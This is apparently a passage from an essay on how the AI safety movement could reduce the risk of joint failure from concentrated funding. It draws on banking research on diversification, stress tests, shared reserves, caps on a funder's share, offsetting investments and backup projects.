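This hedge protects only against being wrong about dates. A monitoring team and a university programme may have the same funder, and both may study a kind of AI system that companies later stop building. The university programme is probably more exposed to a design change, because companies have more time to make one before its students finish.

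## Ways to reduce joint failure and what they cost

An organisation can make itself safer by spreading its risks more widely, but research on banks shows that this can make joint failure more likely. If all banks diversify in the same way, they become more alike, so an event that ruins one is more likely to ruin the rest.

### When everyone diversifies the same way

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed this with a model that *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) later extended. In the model, two banks each own one asset. Each asset is equally likely to end up worth anything from zero to s, independently of the other. A bank fails if its holdings end up worth less than d. If d is a tenth of s, each bank fails 10% of the time and both fail 1% of the time.

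Now let each bank swap a share r of its asset for the same share of the other's. For r between d/s and one half, the chances of failure are:

a given bank fails: (d/s)² / (2r(1 − r))

both banks fail: (d/s)² / (1 − r)

| Share swapped | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |

Suppose the assets end up worth 0.15s and 0.02s. If the banks had swapped nothing, only the second would fail. If they had swapped half, each would hold 0.085s and both would fail. Such cases are rarer than those in which a good asset makes up for a bad one, so swapping half makes each bank less likely to fail. But it also leaves the banks with the same assets, so if one fails, both do.

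Whether the two banks should swap half depends on how much worse it is to lose both than one. An economy can absorb the failure of one bank, but many failures at once leave borrowers without other lenders. If losing both banks is exactly twice as bad as losing one, they should swap half. If it is any worse, a smaller swap is better. If it is 5 to 57 times as bad, swapping a fifth is better than swapping half or nothing. A small swap works well because it provides most of the safety, and most of the extra joint risk comes from swapping more.

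Cadenas and colleagues object that the harm disappears if banks and regulators use value-at-risk, as many do. They find that diversification then lowers each bank's risk without raising the system's. But they measure the system's risk by adding the two banks' positions together. If both banks swap the same share, the total does not change, so this measure could not detect any harm from the swap. It also counts one bank's surplus against the other's shortfall. That makes sense if the stronger bank would rescue the weaker one, but separate banks, like separate charities, have no duty to do so.

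In *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, thought that something like this had happened before the 2008 crisis. Banks, insurers and hedge funds had all moved into whichever business looked most profitable. Each firm looked more diversified as it added new lines of business, but the industry became less diversified because the firms all added the same ones. The average correlation between hedge fund strategies rose from about zero at the turn of the century to around 0.35 by 2008, and the average correlation between whole sectors of finance was above 0.9 from 2004 to 2007. Volatility may explain part of the rise among hedge funds, because 2008 was turbulent, but it can't explain the high figure for sectors, because 2004 to 2007 were calm years. The sector figure may be inflated for a different reason, since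 Haldane illustrated it with cumulative returns, and any two series that climb steadily through a boom will look closely correlated.

He also blamed the rules, because regulators had written credit ratings and similar risk models into their requirements, which led firms to measure risk alike and react alike when it rose. A movement could make the same mistake by having every group follow the same good advice. If every AI safety group had to limit its largest funder to 40% of its income, and each filled the gap from the same three donors, the groups would end up with nearly identical lists of funders.

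### Two organisations and two funders

The banks in Wagner's model can offset a bad asset with a good one, but a charity that loses a funder usually can't count on another funder to give more than it promised. So the result depends on whether the charity can keep going on its remaining funding. In an example with two organisations and two funders, each funder has a 10% chance of collapsing, independently of the other.

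| How the organisations raise their money | Each closes | Both close |
|---|---|---|
| One funder each | 10% | 1% |
| Both split their budgets evenly between the funders, and can survive losing half | 1% | 1% |
| Both split their budgets evenly between the funders, and cannot survive losing half | 19% | 19% |

Splitting the funding is clearly better if the organisations can survive on half their income. Each one's chance of closing falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of losing both stays at 1%. If they can't survive on half, splitting is worse, because either funder's collapse closes both organisations. On average, 1.8 of the two organisations survive with one funder each, 1.98 if they split the funding and can survive on half, and 1.62 if they split it and can't.

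Which case applies depends largely on reserves. An organisation with six months' spending in the bank that loses half its income can carry on unchanged for a year, or for two years if it cuts its spending by a quarter. Without reserves, it has to halve its spending almost at once, and some work cannot be done at half size. For example, a laboratory that pays for one large experiment may get nothing from half of it.

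### Stress tests

A stress test estimates which institutions would survive a hypothetical bad event. In 2009, Haldane criticized banks' tests for looking at each institution alone and called for tests of the whole system. He also recommended snowball sampling, a method from network research in which the investigator starts with one institution and traces its financial links to the next. He thought this might have revealed the importance of LTCM in 1998 and of the insurer AIG in early 2007, because most of the largest institutions were only two or three links away from them.

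In a dense network nearly everyone is two or three links from everyone else, so short distances alone would not have singled out AIG. An investigator would also have needed to know the size of each exposure. For an AI safety organisation, the investigator would need to know each funder's share of the budget, where that funder's wealth comes from, how much of the promised money is already in cash, and how many months the organisation could last. The investigator would then do the same for organisations that depend on the ones that closed, such as a research group that recruited from a closed training programme.

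A reverse stress test starts from the disaster instead and looks for the smallest event that could cause it. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* applies this to banks and ranks them by how much each contributes to the worst-case shock. To measure how concentrated the danger is, it divides 1 by the sum of the squared contributions, the same calculation as the effective number of independent funders. As links between banks pass on losses more strongly, the worst shock becomes concentrated in fewer banks. For AI safety, the disaster might be half of the field's independent researchers losing their jobs within a year. One funder's exit is the obvious cause, so the test would be more informative if the investigator ruled it out and looked for the next smallest event.

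A long record without trouble does not replace a test. Haldane explains that networks with a few large hubs cope well with random failures, because most of these happen at the edge, but badly with the loss of a hub. Small charities open and close every year without much effect on AI safety as a whole, but this is little evidence of what would happen without its main funder.

A stress test costs little money, but nobody has a strong reason to run one. Haldane called information about the whole network a public good and thought the authorities should collect it. A movement has no authorities. Its largest funder has the best information, but it would be testing what happens if it disappeared, and grantees may not want to tell it how weak their finances are. An outside accountant trusted by several funders might do better. Publishing a list of the weakest organisations could also lead their staff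 to leave. Publishing only totals would avoid this. Whoever runs the test also needs to fix the scenarios in advance, so that nobody can switch to a milder one, as Celsius did when it could not pass its own test.

The table below is a rough stress test of AI safety work under the three shocks from the first section. The entries show the expected direction of change in the amount or usefulness of each kind of work, and the main reason. They are this author's judgements, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

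| Kind of work | Loss of the largest funder | Scandal elsewhere in the movement | Sharp turn in AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on training methods | Down, though AI companies would hire some of the researchers | Little change, because others can check published results | Down if faster, because people may be unable to judge the models; up if stalled, because researchers can catch up |
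| Interpretability | Down, for the same reason | Little change | Up if models' written reasoning becomes less informative, provided the methods work on new designs |
| Outside evaluation of AI companies | Sharply down, because money from the companies would compromise the evaluators | Down, because readers cannot repeat the tests | Mixed if faster, because the need grows while evaluators fall behind; down if stalled, because the need is less urgent |
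| Policy research and advocacy | Down, but less for groups with donors of their own | Sharply down, because officials can refuse to meet them | Mixed if faster, because officials pay attention but laws take years; down if stalled, because earlier warnings look wrong |
| Training and career support | Sharply down, because students have no reserves | Down, because good recruits have other options | Down if faster, because students finish too late; up if stalled |
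| Public data on AI progress | Down, because there is little commercial reason to collect it | Small fall, if others can check the data | Up, because people need to know whether the trend has changed |
| Safety teams inside AI companies | Little change | Little change | Mixed if faster, because budgets grow but deadlines shrink; down if stalled, because companies cut costs |

Working on a variety of subjects already gives some protection against a turn in AI progress, because some areas would gain and others would lose, as the last column shows. It gives almost no protection against the loss of the main funder, which would hurt every group except company safety teams. Hiring an interpretability researcher instead of a policy analyst would not reduce that harm, but finding a second funder would.

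The shocks may also arrive together, and an organisation that could survive any one of them might not survive two. A stall that halved the price of AI shares would combine the shocks in the first and last columns, and company safety teams, which look safe in the first column, would lose money too. Fraud by a large funder would combine the shocks in the first two columns, as FTX's did.

An agreement about what to do when the shock comes is a cheap addition to a stress test. Haldane's model for this was the World Health Organization's outbreak network, set up in 2000, which linked more than 120 institutions. The WHO issued a global alert about the disease SARS on 12 March 2003, and five days later scientists in 11 laboratories were working together on a test. A movement's equivalent could be as simple as a list of which funders will share information about stranded grantees and who can approve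 a bridging grant.

### Reserves and longer grants

Reserves work against almost any shock because they don't depend on predicting it. They cost less than they seem to, since the money can still be spent later. Philanthropists gave AI safety work roughly $540 million in 2025, so adding six months of reserves across the field would take a one-time sum of about $270 million. If money did 10% more good when spent this year than next, holding that sum would cost the equivalent of $27 million a year, minus any interest earned. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years would estimate a much higher cost. Reserves must also be held in something that keeps its value during the shock, which Terra's bitcoin and FTX's own token did not.

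Several organisations could share one reserve. Suppose twenty organisations each have an independent 10% chance of needing $1 million in a given year. Separate reserves would take $20 million in total, but a common pool of $5 million would be enough about 99% of the time. This works only if the needs are independent. If all twenty lose the same funder and each needs $1 million, the pool can cover only five of them. A shared reserve, like the senior tranche of a mortgage pool, therefore protects well against independent losses but poorly against joint failure.

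Longer grants spread the loss of a funder over several years, but they make it harder for the funder to change its mind. Suppose a funder makes three-year grants of $1 million a year and learns after the first year that a fifth of the projects are not worth continuing. It still owes those projects $2 million each, which together is about 13% of all the money it promised. It could keep a right to cancel, but a grantee who fears cancellation is not much better off than one with a yearly grant. A compromise is to renew grants each year and promise six months of extra funding to anyone whose grant ends, which costs a quarter as much in this example. Both a long grant and this promise survive the funder's collapse only if someone else holds the money.

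### Varied income and caps on one funder's share

Having several sources of income can help a charity survive the loss of one. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is diversification of revenue good for nonprofit financial health* gives the example of an organisation that gets all its money from government contracts and may not survive losing them. If half its money came from private grants instead, the loss would be serious but not necessarily fatal. The article also lists risk as an argument against diversifying, and compares a person who puts savings in a slow-growing account with one who buys mutual funds. An organisation can likewise replace one dependable source with several volatile ones.

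Researchers have generally associated varied income with greater stability, but *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* finds that more varied revenue harmed the financial health of emergency nonprofits in the United States. It uses the tax filings of 11,335 of these organisations from 2003 to 2020. Organisations in trouble may look for new sources of money, which would make variety appear harmful even if it were not. The study uses a statistical method designed to reduce this problem, though no such method removes it entirely.

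Even if this result is right, it is weak evidence about how many foundations an AI safety group should have. Studies of this kind usually compare types of income, such as donations, contracts and fees, so a charity funded by ten foundations can look as concentrated as a charity funded by one. The emergency groups are also unusual, because donations to them surge after disasters. A more plausible lesson is that every additional source of income takes staff time. Someone has to write the applications, satisfy different reporting rules and run the trading arm or the fundraising dinner. In a group of eight people, that could easily be a full-time job.

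Rules about a maximum share have another problem, which follows from the two-funder example. Suppose an organisation can survive losing at most 30% of its income, and each of its funders has an independent 10% chance of leaving.

| Sources of income | Chance of closing |
|---|---|
| One funder | 10% |
| Two funders paying half each | 19% |
| Two funders paying 70% and 30% | 10% |
| Four funders paying a quarter each | 5.2% |
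| Ten funders paying a tenth each | 1.3% |

A cap of 50% would encourage this organisation to move from the first row to the second, nearly doubling its risk. Whether a cap helps depends on whether it is below the share of funding the organisation could survive losing, and whether there are enough funders to meet it, which in AI safety there often aren't. If a group could raise $3 million from its main funder and only $500,000 from everyone else, a 50% cap would shrink its budget from $3.5 million to $1 million.

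Matching is a gentler version, because grantees don't have to turn money away first. Coefficient Giving says it has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts one for one, to encourage grantees to find more donors. The drawback is that the matching funder lets other people's preferences direct its money, so a group that is good at charming donors would get more than an equally useful group that is not.

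### Independent funders and regrantors

A movement can also diversify by creating new funders. One test of whether it needs them is whether each important organisation could replace its main funder within a year.

Different funders can also suit different grants. An institution needs months of investigation to decide whether to give $100 million, but the same process would be far too burdensome for someone asking for $100,000 to start a project. Because policy groups need donors who fit their politics, Coefficient Giving mostly advises other donors instead of pooling their money in a central fund.

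Regranting, in which a funder gives outsiders budgets to make grants on its behalf, gets some of the same benefits more easily, and a funder can set it up in weeks. But it diversifies judgement, not the source of the money, so the Future Fund's grantmakers all lost their budgets on the same day.

New foundations with their own money would fix that, but they would cost more and probably take experienced staff from the existing ones. If they recruit from the same circle, they may also end up with the same opinions. Hiring some people from outside, such as the many aid workers who lost their jobs in 2025, would reduce both the loss of staff and the overlap in opinions, although these hires would need time to learn a technical field.

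Warren Buffett made the opposite choice in 2006, when he pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own of similar size. This saved the cost of a second staff and gave the money to people with experience. It also meant that one set of people decided how to use two fortunes, and that a scandal at the Gates Foundation could affect both. Buffett has since said the foundation will receive nothing from his estate.

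### Investments that offset the donors' main holdings

Donors who plan to give later also have to choose what to own in the meantime. The good they do is the value of their investments multiplied by the good that each dollar does when they give it. Its average is:

average value × average good per dollar + covariance between the two

The covariance is negative if an investment tends to be worth most when the movement is rich. For example, suppose AI shares are equally likely to rise by 60% or fall by 40%. The movement's large donors own a lot of them, so a dollar does 1.2 units of good after a fall, when money is scarce, and 0.8 after a rise. The table compares $1 invested in AI shares, in bonds and in an asset that gains when AI shares fall.

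| Investment | Value if AI shares rise | Value if they fall | Average value | Average good if money is worth more after a fall | Average good if money is worth more after a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $1.60 | $0.60 | $1.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Bonds | $1.03 | $1.03 | $1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Offsetting asset | $0.60 | $1.40 | $1.00 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

In the fifth column, the asset with the worst average return does the most good. A donor who looked only at financial returns would choose the shares, which do the least good.

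The last column makes the opposite assumption, which is plausible for AI safety. AI shares may rise because AI is improving quickly, in which case safety work could be more urgent and a dollar could do more good, even though the movement has more money. A donor with this view should want to own AI shares. The disagreement therefore depends on whether rapid progress increases the need for money faster than it increases the donors' fortunes. The case for owning AI shares was stronger when the movement's money came mainly from other industries. Now that several of its largest donors own AI shares, a boom would bring in billions without any help from smaller donors, whose money would be needed more in a crash.

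The figures of 0.8 and 1.2 assume that returns to the movement's money diminish fairly quickly. If they diminish much more slowly, as Tomasik guessed, and the movement's whole fortune is in these shares, the figures would be about 0.93 and 1.07. AI shares would then do 1.07 units of good, more than bonds. Offsetting is therefore worth a modest sacrifice of return for most donors, and a large one only for those who think a shortage of money would do serious damage.

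Donors with small savings can own fewer technology shares than an index fund does. They can't offset the movement's exposure, since the founders of Anthropic alone have pledged more than $100 billion in shares, but their own gifts will be worth more in a bad year. The big holders could reduce the exposure by selling gradually and buying other assets. They would pay tax on some of these sales and give up possible gains, and they might lower the price for other holders. Most of the Anthropic founders' shares are also locked up until late 2027, so for now the founders could only plan to sell them. Hedges can also become less reliable, as government bonds have since 2019.

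### Work that pays off when other work fails

The same logic applies to projects. Suppose a movement's main plan has an 80% chance of success, and one success is enough. The movement can add one of two projects. The first has a 15% chance of success whether or not the main plan works. The second is a backup that has a 50% chance of success if the main plan fails and is useless otherwise, so its overall chance is 10%. A grantmaker who compares 15% with 10% will choose the first project, which raises the movement's chance of success from 80% to 83%. The backup would raise it to 90%. An independent project would need a 50% chance of success to do as well.

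Grantmakers could find such projects by naming the main plan and asking applicants how their project would perform if that plan had already failed, as well as how likely the project is to succeed. In AI safety, candidates include methods for examining models that have stopped writing out their reasoning, legal help for employees who report problems after a company has shut out its evaluators, and plans for responding to an AI system that has escaped control.

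The yearly cost of this kind of work is easy to overlook, and because the work rarely has results to show, funders will usually cut it first when money is short. A backup may also fail for the same reason as the safeguard it is meant to back up. For example, if the plan for responding to an escaped AI system assumes that the company will cooperate, it depends on the same cooperation as the evaluations that failed to prevent the escape.

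### The case against diversifying

Most of these remedies give up some expected good. Suppose a movement spends $100 million a year on projects that do 10 units of good per million dollars. It then moves $20 million to projects that do only 8 units per million but would survive a shock that destroys the others. Total good falls from 1,000 units a year to 960. If the per-million figures already account for the chance of the shock, the movement gives up 40 expected units a year so that some of its projects would survive.

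At a 5% yearly chance of the shock, that is worthwhile if having the surviving projects saves at least 800 further units, or most of a year's work, when the shock happens. A movement that would otherwise need several years to rebuild could easily gain that much. At a 1% chance, the projects would have to save 4,000 units, or four years' work, so the insurance is harder to justify. It isn't worthwhile at either probability for a movement that could recruit new staff and donors within a few months, so the reasons to accept correlated bets still apply to fields that can restart quickly.

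Large funders also have advantages that many smaller ones would lack. They can afford specialists, compare hundreds of applications and see the whole field, so they can notice when two grants depend on the same assumption. Ten funders that each choose their favourites may all choose the same ones without knowing it. As with the two banks, having more funders does not solve this problem unless they also make different choices.

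A funder's size matters most in a crisis. Open Philanthropy could invite applications from the Future Fund's stranded grantees within days because it had money, staff and knowledge of the field. If the same wealth had been split among fifteen small foundations, each might have waited to see what the others would do. LTCM's rescue also depended on the Federal Reserve bringing together a few very large banks. But if a movement has only one large funder and that funder fails, nobody can rescue its grantees. A few large funders with unrelated fortunes would avoid both problems, but that is harder to arrange than a larger number of foundations, because their founders must have made their money in different ways.
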